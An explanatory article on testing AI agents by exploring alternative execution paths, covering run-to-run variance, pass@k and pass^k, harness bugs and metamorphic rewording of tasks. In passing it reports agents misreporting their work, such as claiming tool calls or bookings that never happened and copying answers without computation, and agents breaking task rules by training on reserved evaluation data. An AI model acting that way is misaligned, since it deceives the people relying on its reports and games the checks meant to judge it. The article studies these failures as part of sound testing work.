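# Exploring alternative execution paths of AI agents to find hidden bugs and measure robustness

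## What is an agent's execution path, and why test the paths it did not take?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions, usually calls to software tools, and reading their results. The same agent may follow different paths when given the same task twice, and some of its failures occur on paths it rarely takes. Path exploration is the part of agent testing that looks for these paths by varying the task, the tools, the simulated user or the agent's own decisions, and checking whether the agent still does its job. Testers use it to find bugs that ordinary tests never reach and to measure robustness, meaning how well performance holds when conditions change.

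Suppose a customer asks an airline's customer-service agent to move her Friday flight to Sunday. Normally, the agent looks up the booking, checks the fare rule (some tickets allow changes only for a fee, and some don't allow them at all), changes the flight and confirms the change to her.

The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, builds the model's context, extracts tool calls from its replies, executes them and adds the results to the context, repeating these steps until the task ends. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. A run is one execution from start to finish. Its path, which many papers call a trajectory, is the sequence of actions and observations in that run.

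A checker is the rule or program that decides whether a run succeeded. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation, so the checker has to look in the database. Checkers can also fail runs that should pass. In one benchmark task, the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the checker marked the run as failed. An unusual path is a reason to inspect the run, and sometimes the fault is in the test.

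### The tree of possible runs

The possible runs of the airline task form a tree. Each number marks a place where two runs can part.

```
Customer asks to move a Friday flight to Sunday
│
├─(1) customer gives the booking code: agent looks up the booking
│   ├─(2) lookup returns the booking
│   │   ├─(3) agent checks the fare rule: a change costs $75
│   │   │   ├─(4) customer accepts the fee: agent changes the flight
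│   │   │   │   ├─(5) seat still free: agent confirms        SUCCESS
│   │   │   │   └─(5) seat sold meanwhile, change fails:
│   │   │   │         agent confirms anyway                  FAILURE
│   │   │   └─(4) customer refuses the fee, wants a refund   ...
│   │   └─(3) agent skips the fare rule, changes for free    FAILURE
│   └─(2) lookup times out                                   ...
└─(1) customer says only "my flight": two bookings match     ...
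```

(1) wording of the request   (2) tool result   (3) model's sampling
(4) customer's reply         (5) order of events
```

A language model writes its reply piece by piece and normally samples each piece at random from weighted candidates, so a fare check that happens in one run can be missing from the next even if nothing else changes. This can happen at any step, but the tree shows it only once to stay readable. The tester can control the other four sources of variation from outside, by writing the request, faking the tool result, scripting the customer or delaying an event. The model's own decisions are harder to control, but a tester can save the agent and its environment at one step (a snapshot) and continue from there with a different action.

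A run with 20 branch points and three options at each has about 3.5 billion possible paths. Most differences between paths are harmless (it hardly matters whether the agent greets the customer before or after the lookup), so testers have to pick the few branches worth forcing the agent to take.

### Why repetition misses rare conditions

Running the task many times and relying on chance to reach different branches is the obvious alternative, but it works badly for rare branches. It does work for common ones, and testers use repeated runs to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

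Suppose a condition, such as a seat being sold during the conversation, occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average. If the runs are independent, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, with *p* = 0.001, which gives 9.5% for 100 runs. A tester needs 693 runs for an even chance and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the agent handles the sold seat correctly half the time, 100 runs have just under a 5% chance of revealing the failure. If a bug needs two unrelated conditions, each present in 1 of 100 runs, 100 runs have about a 1% chance of including one where both occur. An airline with a million such conversations a year would still meet the 1-in-1,000 condition about a thousand times.

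Even this arithmetic is optimistic, because it assumes that test runs meet rare conditions as often as real use does, and they cannot meet some conditions at all. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code, its coding agent, that cleared the model's older reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour. The change was meant to clear the reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, seemed forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10. According to InfoQ (2026), it kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. A test suite whose sessions never sit idle for over an hour cannot find this bug, however many times it runs. A single test that simulates the pause and then inspects the context over the next few turns would probably have caught it.

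Users noticed the drop in quality, but their complaints were a poor substitute for such a test. Two other changes were also lowering quality in the same weeks. Each affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, stressed that all three problems were in the harness, not the models.

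### Bugs that need a particular model behaviour

The idle-session bug needed an unusual pause. Other bugs occur only when the model produces an unusual output and the harness code mishandles it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call these agent-reactive bugs in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*. Neither reading the harness code nor testing the model alone will identify them.

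Their evidence comes from the public bug trackers of four projects: Codex and Gemini-CLI, the command-line coding agents of OpenAI and Google, and LangChain and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents. They collected all 32,373 issues that users had filed up to April 2026. Keyword filters removed feature requests and questions, then bugs whose reproduction steps never reach a call to the model, leaving 11,288 issues. They kept the 3,037 that had a linked code change or enough commenters to analyse. Two of the researchers read these by hand and found 255 (8.4%) in which the bug's appearance depends on a specific response from the model.

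That percentage describes much-discussed issues in four projects, so it is not an estimate of how common these bugs are in use. The labels also received limited double-checking. The two annotators independently labeled an initial 5% sample, then divided the other 95% between them and discussed the doubtful cases. They report no agreement score.

The taxonomy classifies each bug by the model behaviour that triggers it and the symptom the user sees. The table shows Chen and colleagues' counts, summed across the four projects.

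| Model behaviour | Silent error | Crash | Error in output | Retry loop | Hang | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a task instruction | 54 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 67 |
| Calls a tool with unexpected argument values | 9 | 19 | 14 | 19 | 1 | 62 |
| Breaks the message format that the parser requires | 19 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 49 |
| Takes a valid action that the harness cannot carry through | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 23 |
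| Fabricates a statement about what it did or saw | 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Returns an empty response | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Overflows the context | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Calls a tool or argument name that does not exist | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 108 | 71 | 34 | 33 | 9 | 255 |

CrewAI issue 668 shows how such a bug unfolds:

1. The model calls a tool named `ask_question` but leaves out the required argument `coworker`.
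2. The harness does not reject the call. It fills the gap with `None`, Python's empty value.
3. The tool's code runs `startswith`, an operation on text, on that value.
4. `None` is not text, so Python raises an error, and the user reads "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'" in place of an answer.

The flaw stays hidden as long as the model supplies the argument. The airline agent would have the same kind of bug if its harness passed on a call to the flight-change tool when the model had left out the new date. A harness bug can also surface when the model makes no mistake. In Gemini-CLI issue 3037, the model wrote a valid commit message (the note that accompanies a code change) that contained backticks. The harness passed the message through the command shell, which treats text between backticks as a command to execute, so the words between them vanished from the message.

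The harness strongly affects what the user sees. In LangChain, unexpected argument values caused crashes in 11 of 12 cases, because its wrappers often pass the underlying error upwards. In Gemini-CLI, the most common result was a retry loop (13 of 29 cases), because that harness often returns the error to the model and lets it try again. A test that checks only for crashes would find far more of these bugs in LangChain than in Gemini-CLI.

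It would also miss the biggest group, the 108 of 255 cases in which the agent carried on fluently but the result was wrong. In Codex issue 6562, the agent reported that it had started the application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request, but the harness had no record of any such tool call. A checker can find a failure like that only by comparing the agent's account with the tool log, so it needs the path as well as the final message.

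These bugs are also hard to reproduce. The model generates the trigger, so a developer who follows the user's steps exactly may get a different response and no bug. The trigger can depend on a long conversation, the state of the user's files and the model version, and bug reports usually preserve little of this. In the thread on CrewAI issue 668, workarounds helped some users and failed for others.

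This leads to arguments about who should fix what. Developers merged a harness fix for 62 of the 255 issues, attributed 39 to the model, and discussed 116 without settling where the fix belonged. When a user suggested that Codex check file versions before overwriting someone's edits, an OpenAI developer replied that they had tried it and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level." A reproducible test would at least show whether a given harness change removes the symptom.

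### What the wider bug studies add

Broader studies find a different mix of bugs. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,268 posts and code snippets about agents that developers were building, most from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Logic errors were the most common type (22.6% on Stack Overflow, 30.2% on GitHub), and the agent's core component was the most bug-prone. Crashes made up 60.6% of the effects on Stack Overflow and 47% on GitHub. Incorrect outputs and silent failures together made up about a fifth on each site, whereas 42% of the agent-reactive bugs were silent errors. The categories do not match exactly, but selection probably explains much of the gap, because developers may not notice a plausible wrong answer, while a crash gives them an error message to post.

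*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) is more useful to a tester because it also records the conditions that trigger bugs. It covers 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks, 273 of which had enough detail to identify a trigger. The configuration of some element (which model, which tool, which storage) played a part in 92% of those, and 8% appeared only with a specific pairing of model and client software. The order of events matters too. In one bug, a request to launch two web searches in parallel led the managing agent to return its final answer before both results were in. The layer that connects the framework to the model had the most bugs, a quarter of the total, yet developers added a test to only 47% of the fixes there, compared with 66% for the layer that coordinates agents. This dataset, too, provides little evidence about the failures that are hardest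 to see, because it leaves out silent and unreported ones.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults sampled from 13,602 issues and code changes in 40 projects. The leading root cause, at 28%, was data schema mismatches, in which one part of the system produces data in a shape that the next part does not accept. Malformed arguments and odd tool results therefore look like a sensible place to start for someone deciding which branches of the tree to force.

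### Older testing ideas, and what "controlled" means

Most methods for doing this adapt ideas from software testing. Fuzzing runs a program on many random or mutated inputs to find crashes. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the result, then checks for that effect, so testers don't need to know the right answer. For example, if a request to change a flight is reworded to be more polite, the agent should still change the same flight. Chaos engineering deliberately breaks parts of a running system, for instance by cutting off a server, to test whether the rest keeps working.

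Controlled concurrency testing is perhaps the most closely related method. It tests programs whose parts, called threads, run at the same time, and it looks for failures that occur only under particular orderings. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) describes a crash in Firefox's JavaScript engine that occurs only if one thread stalls just before a particular statement while another finishes a registration and then makes an illegal memory access. The timing window is so narrow that even a huge number of repeated runs seldom hits it. A controlled scheduler chooses which thread runs at each point and records its choices, so testers can replay a failing run exactly.

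For agents, "controlled" means that the tester makes one known change, records it, and can repeat it. Such a change is called a perturbation. In the airline task, the tester might have the flight-change tool return "seat no longer available" on its first call, leave everything else alone, and save that setting with the run. If the tester had also reworded the request, nobody could tell which change led the agent to confirm a flight that did not exist.

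Testers have less control over an agent than over threads, because making the same change again does not reproduce the same run. The model still samples its responses, so a tester has to run both the changed and the unchanged task several times before concluding that the change caused a difference. For agent-reactive bugs, Chen and colleagues suggest saving the model response that triggered the bug and feeding it to the harness in place of a live model. Developers can then test a repair without waiting for the model to produce the same response again, although such a test does not measure how often the live model would produce it.

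## How much does an agent vary when nothing around it changes?

If the airline agent skips the fare check in one of every five ordinary runs, a skipped check after a perturbation is very weak evidence that the perturbation caused it. Testers therefore need to measure consistency first, meaning how similar repeated runs are when nothing changes.

### Where the variation comes from

The obvious source of variation is sampling. Before writing each token (a word or part of one), the model gives every candidate a score *z*, and the software picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and lowering it favours the top candidate. If "search" has a 51% chance at temperature 1 and "look" has 49%, the agent will write each in about half of its runs. At temperature 0 the software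 takes the candidate with the highest score, so the agent should write "search" every time.

In practice, the model will sometimes write "look". Computers round most numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's scores are computed from very long sums, so when two candidate words are nearly tied, an error in the last digits can change which one scores higher. The chosen word then becomes part of the model's input at every later step.

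Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that the order of additions changes between identical requests mainly because server load varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). A provider processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the code may add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A tester's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same model. A common earlier explanation was that the parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, but the company argued that the computation rarely contains an addition that depends on which part finishes first.

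The remedy is batch-invariant code, which adds the numbers in the same order at any batch size. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), Thinking Machines got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs without such code and 1,000 matching outputs with it, at an overhead of about 34%. Morph sells a code-editing model and is reporting these figures second-hand.

The agent's surroundings vary too. A web page may load slowly, a search engine may reorder its results, or a simulated user may phrase the same request differently. The model can also change while its name stays the same. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) fixed the agent versions and model names in its experiments, but notes that a hosting company can change the build, load and routing behind a name at any time. Testers who use a hosted model can therefore confirm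 only that they changed nothing themselves.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

To estimate pass@k (at least one success in *k* runs) and pass^k (*k* successes), testers run each task *m* times and count the successes, *c*. They then average these quantities over all tasks:

pass@k: 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k: C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The formula for pass^k therefore gives the share of all groups of *k* recorded runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent solves a task in 7 of 10 runs, there are 120 possible groups of three runs, and 35 of them contain only successes, so the task's pass^3 is 0.29. Only one group contains no successes, so the task's pass@3 is 0.99. Cubing 7/10 would give 0.34 for pass^3. This method overestimates on average, because an observed success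 rate that is too high raises the cube more than one that is too low by the same amount reduces it.

When *k* is 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate, pass@1. Agents with the same pass@1 can still behave very differently. Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, and agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.80. If A's runs are independent, its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and its pass@5 is above 0.999, while B's pass^5 and pass@5 are both 0.80.

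These agents need different tests. One run of each task is enough to find every task B fails, and a single failure on a perturbed version of a task B normally solves is evidence that the perturbation had an effect. With A, five runs of an unchanged task include at least one failure 67% of the time, so a tester should expect a failure in five perturbed runs even if the perturbation has no effect.

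A's overall score would not show this. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, its standard deviation across full runs would be only 1.8 percentage points, because lucky passes and unlucky failures mostly cancel out.

### Ten runs of the same benchmark

Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), has the largest set of repeated runs so far. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a coding agent must fix a real GitHub issue and unit tests check the fix. They combined three models with two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, and ran each combination ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 task runs. The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved and its standard deviation across the ten repeats.

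| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

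The best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points above the worst, depending on the row and the temperature. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent would differ by two points or more about a third of the time. If a paper runs an old and a new version once each and reports a two-point gain, the new version may therefore be no better than the old one.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six rows, and in four of them the spread was larger. The increases may be chance, because ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter either way. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by between 11 and 15 points; its developers recommend running it at temperature 1. Retries show more directly that temperature 0 does not make an agent deterministic. At that setting, Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym solved 35.4% of tasks with one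 attempt and about 60% with five, whereas a deterministic agent would never solve a task on a later attempt that it had failed on the first.

An agent's results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than its overall score does. At its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of tasks in at least one of five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5), so its results were mixed on about 37% of tasks. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the figure was 27%.

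Bjarnason and colleagues also measured the first token at which two runs of the same task differ. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. Both are very early in a run, so temperature 0 delays the difference only slightly.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to make a class in the Django web framework iterable. The two runs matched for the first 93 tokens. Then the model wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues see this as a small difference cascading into a failure. That is plausible, but two runs can't establish it. In the failing run,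 the model did find the correct file and made its mistake later, when it placed the code.

How many runs are enough depends on the size of the gain a tester wants to detect. For two agents with the same standard deviation σ and a true difference Δ, the usual approximation is

*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

runs of each agent, where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the median σ of 1.5 points, a two-point gain takes 9 runs of each agent and a one-point gain takes 36. Each of these is a run of the whole benchmark, so the one-point comparison requires 36,000 task runs. Even then, it shows only that one agent is better on these 500 tasks.

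These results come from three open-weight models that were well below the frontier by late 2026. Both harnesses also keep the whole conversation in the context. Many products shorten or summarise it as they go, which could add variation.

### Newer models

More recent models still vary a lot. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, October 2026) reports repeated runs on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks graded mostly by scripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed five runs on each of 87 tasks. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time, so a single pass is weak evidence that the agent can do a task reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on record for a genetic variant annotation task, but its five repeats scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

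They then ran a 50-task subset five times with each of five models and counted the tasks whose result changed between pass, partial credit and fail. These tasks made up 18% of the subset for GPT-5.6 Sol, 22% for Claude Opus 5, 24% for Muse Spark 1.2, 28% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Ranking the models by these numbers would be a mistake. In the 87-task campaign, which included the same 50 tasks and used the same settings, only 25% of Sonnet 4.6's tasks were unstable. A random draw of 50 from that set should contain about 13 unstable tasks, but the second campaign found 23. Sediqin and colleagues report both figures and conclude that a verdict from five runs is itself a sample. A change on the provider's side between the campaigns could also explain the difference. Either way, consistency measurements need repeating as much as success rates do.

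Newer models are not clearly more stable either. Claude Opus 5.5's result changed between runs on 38% of the 50 tasks, compared with 22% for its predecessor. But it varied less than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a second benchmark where agents work in a command line. Five recent configurations had 180 recorded passes between them on Terminal-Bench, and in 68 of these the agent failed at least one of five runs. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figure was 21 of 43. The Terminal-Bench runs came from a public leaderboard, so each used its submitter's own harness and settings.

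A stable result can still be misleading. One Gemini task had a perfect recorded score, but all five repeats scored zero. It still counted as stable because the stability rule only requires the repeats to agree with each other. Sediqin and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark's grading code reproduced each score, whether the agent had worked out its answer, and whether it had reported its result truthfully. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes were stable and met all three conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the steadiest of the five models, had copied the answer or written it down without a traceable computation in 10 of its 18 passes.

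Averages over a small benchmark can look reassuring for the same reason that agent A's score did. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test conversations. The agent's overall quality score barely moved, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.9. In the automatic pass/fail checks, 15 conversations passed every time and one always failed. The other 16, half of the benchmark, gave mixed results, although *AgentLens* describes the variance as concentrated in a small set of unstable points. Some of the variation may also come from the simulated user, which was played by a language model.

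### Separating the causes

The way to find out which sources of variation matter most is to remove them one at a time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (April 2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues tried this on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. The test was worth running because an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

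They first tried to remove randomness from the model by running three smaller models at temperature 0 with batch-invariant code, so that the same input should always produce the same reply. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but it fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The mixed result is not very surprising, because a deterministic agent can repeat its mistakes as consistently as its successes.

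UI-TARS-1.5 still solved 29.0% of tasks in an average run, well above its pass^3. If the batch-invariant code worked as intended, the remaining variation must have come from the desktop, for example from a window still loading when the agent took its screenshot. Giving each agent one fixed plan to reuse in every run undid most of the damage for Qwen3-VL-8B, made almost no difference for OpenCUA and lowered UI-TARS-1.5 to 16.9%.

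The other experiments used stronger models. The table shows pass^3 in percent.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6 | 55.7 | 35.5 |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Clearer instructions, plus a plan drawn from earlier runs | 61.8 | 63.2 | 43.5 |

Clearer instructions helped all three models, and GPT-5 gained 12 points. When a request allows several reasonable readings, the agent may choose a different one each time, and the checker accepts only some of them. The finding therefore reflects vague benchmark tasks as much as unreliable agents. Part of the gain is probably artificial, though, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues consulted the evaluation script when they rewrote the instructions. They tried to leave out details that would make the tasks trivial,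 but real users rarely describe what they want in terms of the test used to judge the result.

Plans drawn from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 but hurt Sonnet 4.6. The researchers suspect that this is because Sonnet tends to solve tasks by writing code, and that the system summarising earlier runs captured the code's effects poorly. The cosmetic changes altered nothing that the tasks depend on, yet Sonnet 4.6 lost more than five points, so an agent's surroundings can affect its reliability even when nothing in them is broken.

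### Tool order and tool arguments

Two runs with different wording may still do the same thing, so comparing tokens exaggerates how much behaviour varies. Comparing tool calls is more useful. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, April 2026) did this with six models that were already old by then: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model ran 19 office-style tasks ten times at temperature 1, for 1,140 runs in total. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models.

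The order of tools varied less than their arguments. The average similarity between two runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tool names and 0.69 for the arguments, where 1 means identical. For example, the agents searched the same mailbox with different keywords or wrote a date in another format. Their final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so a test that checks for a particular sentence will keep failing even when the agent has done nothing wrong.

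The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 is partly a result of how Yagubyan measures it. Suppose one run of the airline task looks up the booking, checks the fare rule and changes the flight, while another skips the fare check. The sequences differ by one edit and the longer one has three calls, so the tool similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The argument score compares the runs step by step. The lookups match, but the second step compares a fare check with a flight change, which counts as a complete mismatch. This gives an argument score of 0.50, even though both runs looked up the same booking and moved it to the same flight. Comparing arguments only where both runs call the same tool would be fairer. It still seems believable that arguments vary more than tool sequences, given how many ways there are to phrase a search.

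Agents were less consistent when requests were vague. The argument score was 0.52 for deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 for the others, which fits the OSWorld result on clearer instructions. Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so a large share of first differences would be expected there anyway.

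### One task, 52 runs per agent

A team that wants an agent for one job cannot average over 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied this situation in September 2026. They gave each agent a working program that predicts which flights will leave late and asked it to improve the program. The score was the chance that the improved program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a punctual one. They combined three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each pairing 52 times.

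All six averages fell within 0.0095 of each other, while the typical standard deviation between runs of a single pairing was 0.0107. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings on the same model by the average of three runs each, the weaker one scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all of this spread came from what the agents did. A few runs were still useful for a team that needed only one good program, because picking the best of three attempts that followed the rules raised the median score by 0.0081.

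In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's data rules, either by training on labelled data reserved for evaluation or by computing features from the batch of flights it was supposed to predict. A test of only three runs would have had about a 9% chance of including such a case. These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the experiment, so a team that picked a run by score alone would quite likely have picked one that broke the rules.

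The two researchers later tried a larger model, GLM-5.3, which scored 0.0091 higher on average. They ran it a day after the smaller one, so a change at the hosting company could account for part of the gain. However, they found no drift within the later batch, and the gain was similar in an earlier experiment where the two models' runs overlapped in time. Someone who compares a perturbed task with a baseline from last week takes the same risk, and can reduce it by alternating changed and unchanged runs on the same day.

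## How can a task be reworded or rearranged to reveal errors?

Customers ask for the same thing in many ways, so an obvious test is to change the request before the run starts. (Changing what the customer says mid-conversation takes other techniques.) A language model can write hundreds of variants in minutes. Judging the results is harder, because a person would normally have to work out the right outcome for each variant.

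Software testers call this the oracle problem, and metamorphic testing gets around it by comparing two runs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the idea to 1998 and illustrates it with the rule that a number and its negative must have the same square. If a program returns different squares for 4,817 and −4,817, it has a bug, even if the tester can't tell which result is wrong.

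### Two relations for the airline task

A metamorphic relation states how the result should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication. For a system *f* and two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂:

R_in(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ R_out(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

Whenever R_in holds between the inputs, R_out must hold between the outputs. If it doesn't, at least one of the outputs is wrong.

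For the airline agent, let *x* be the customer's request and *f*(*x*) the booking in the airline's database when the run ends. A tester could then write:

Paraphrase: *x*₂ means the same as *x*₁ ⇒ *f*(*x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁)

Changed date: *x*₂ asks for a flight one day later than *x*₁ ⇒ the flight in *f*(*x*₂) leaves one day later than the flight in *f*(*x*₁), and the rest of the booking is the same

"Move my Friday flight to Sunday" and "I can't make Friday any more, could you put me on Sunday's flight?" must lead to the same booking. If the customer asks for Monday instead, the agent must book Monday. The runs being compared must start from identical copies of the database, and the airline must have a free seat at the same fare on both Sunday and Monday. Otherwise, a correct agent could fail the test.

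An agent that never changes any booking always satisfies the paraphrase relation but violates the date relation. An agent that always books one day too late satisfies both relations, and comparing its runs with each other will never reveal the error.

Cho and colleagues measured this blind spot with LLMorph, a tool that applies 36 relations to language tasks such as answering questions about a text. They ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all old models by late 2026, and 18% of the tests violated their relation. The researchers also had an answer key, so they could count the wrong answers that the relations missed. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and the relations flagged only about a quarter of those. In another 11% of the tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed anyway, so either the model got the changed input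 wrong or the violation was a false alarm.

### Eight ways to restate a problem

A task can be restated in ways other than paraphrasing. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic comparison, using eight relations of three types. The airline versions in the table are illustrations.

| Type | Relation | Airline version |
|---|---|---|
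| Structural | Identity (no change) | Move my Friday flight to Sunday. My booking code is K7Q2. |
| Structural | Paraphrase | Booking K7Q2 is for Friday, but I'd like to fly on Sunday instead. |
| Structural | Reordered facts | My booking code is K7Q2. Move my Friday flight to Sunday. |
| Verbosity | Expansion | The original, plus "The booking code is the one printed on my ticket." |
| Verbosity | Contraction | K7Q2, Friday to Sunday please. |
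| Contextual | Academic setting | For an exercise in my travel management course, move my Friday flight... |
| Contextual | Business setting | My client has postponed our meeting, so move my Friday flight... |
| Contextual | Contrast | The original, plus "Last month I moved a Monday flight to Tuesday, but this is a different trip." |

The identity transformation is the baseline, because any difference between two runs of the same text comes from sampling. The contrast transformation is a control that does not strictly preserve the meaning. The other six transformations should leave the answer unchanged.

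De Zarzà and colleagues applied all eight to 19 problems from fields such as physics, chemistry and economics, and tested seven models on them. They call the models agents, but the models had no tools and only wrote out solutions. Software converted each solution and a reference solution into lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning, then scored how similar the two were, with 1 as a perfect match. A solution counted as stable if its score differed from the score on the original wording by less than 0.05.

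| Model | Average score | Average size of change | Stable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.529 | 0.072 | 69.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 0.109 | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.470 | 0.107 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 0.143 | 64.5% |
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% |

Model size alone does not seem to predict stability. The headline finding is that smaller models can be more stable than larger ones, but this is clearly true only of the two Qwen3 models. The larger gpt-oss model was more stable than the smaller one on both measures, and the two Hermes models each did better on one measure.

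Placing the problem in an academic or business setting made little difference to most models' scores. Reordering the facts lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 0.171 on average and gpt-oss-20b's by 0.270. Adding a contrasting case lowered every model's score, by 0.088 to 0.449. Some of that drop may be harmless, because a model that discusses the contrasting case before solving the problem writes a response less like the reference, even if its answer is right.

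The main weakness of this experiment is its similarity score, which can be higher for a solution with one wrong number than for a correct solution that uses a different method. The researchers also ran each variant only once, so no single change in score can be attributed to the wording. Some of these relations transfer poorly to agents that take actions. Saying that a physics problem comes from an exam doesn't change its answer, but an agent told that a request is "for an exercise in my course" might reasonably ask whether the customer wants her real booking changed.

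### Searching for wordings that cause errors

Fixed rules like these produce many variants that the agent handles easily. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *INTENTEST*, built a tool, also known as TAI3, that looks for the ones most likely to cause an error. It works from the documentation of the agent's tools:

1. A language model divides the possible values of each tool parameter into valid, invalid and underspecified, then divides these into narrower classes. For the new date of a flight, "Sunday" is valid, "June 31" is invalid and "some time next week" is underspecified.
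2. It writes one plain task for each class. The agent should carry out a valid request, reject or question an invalid one, and ask for the missing detail in an underspecified one.
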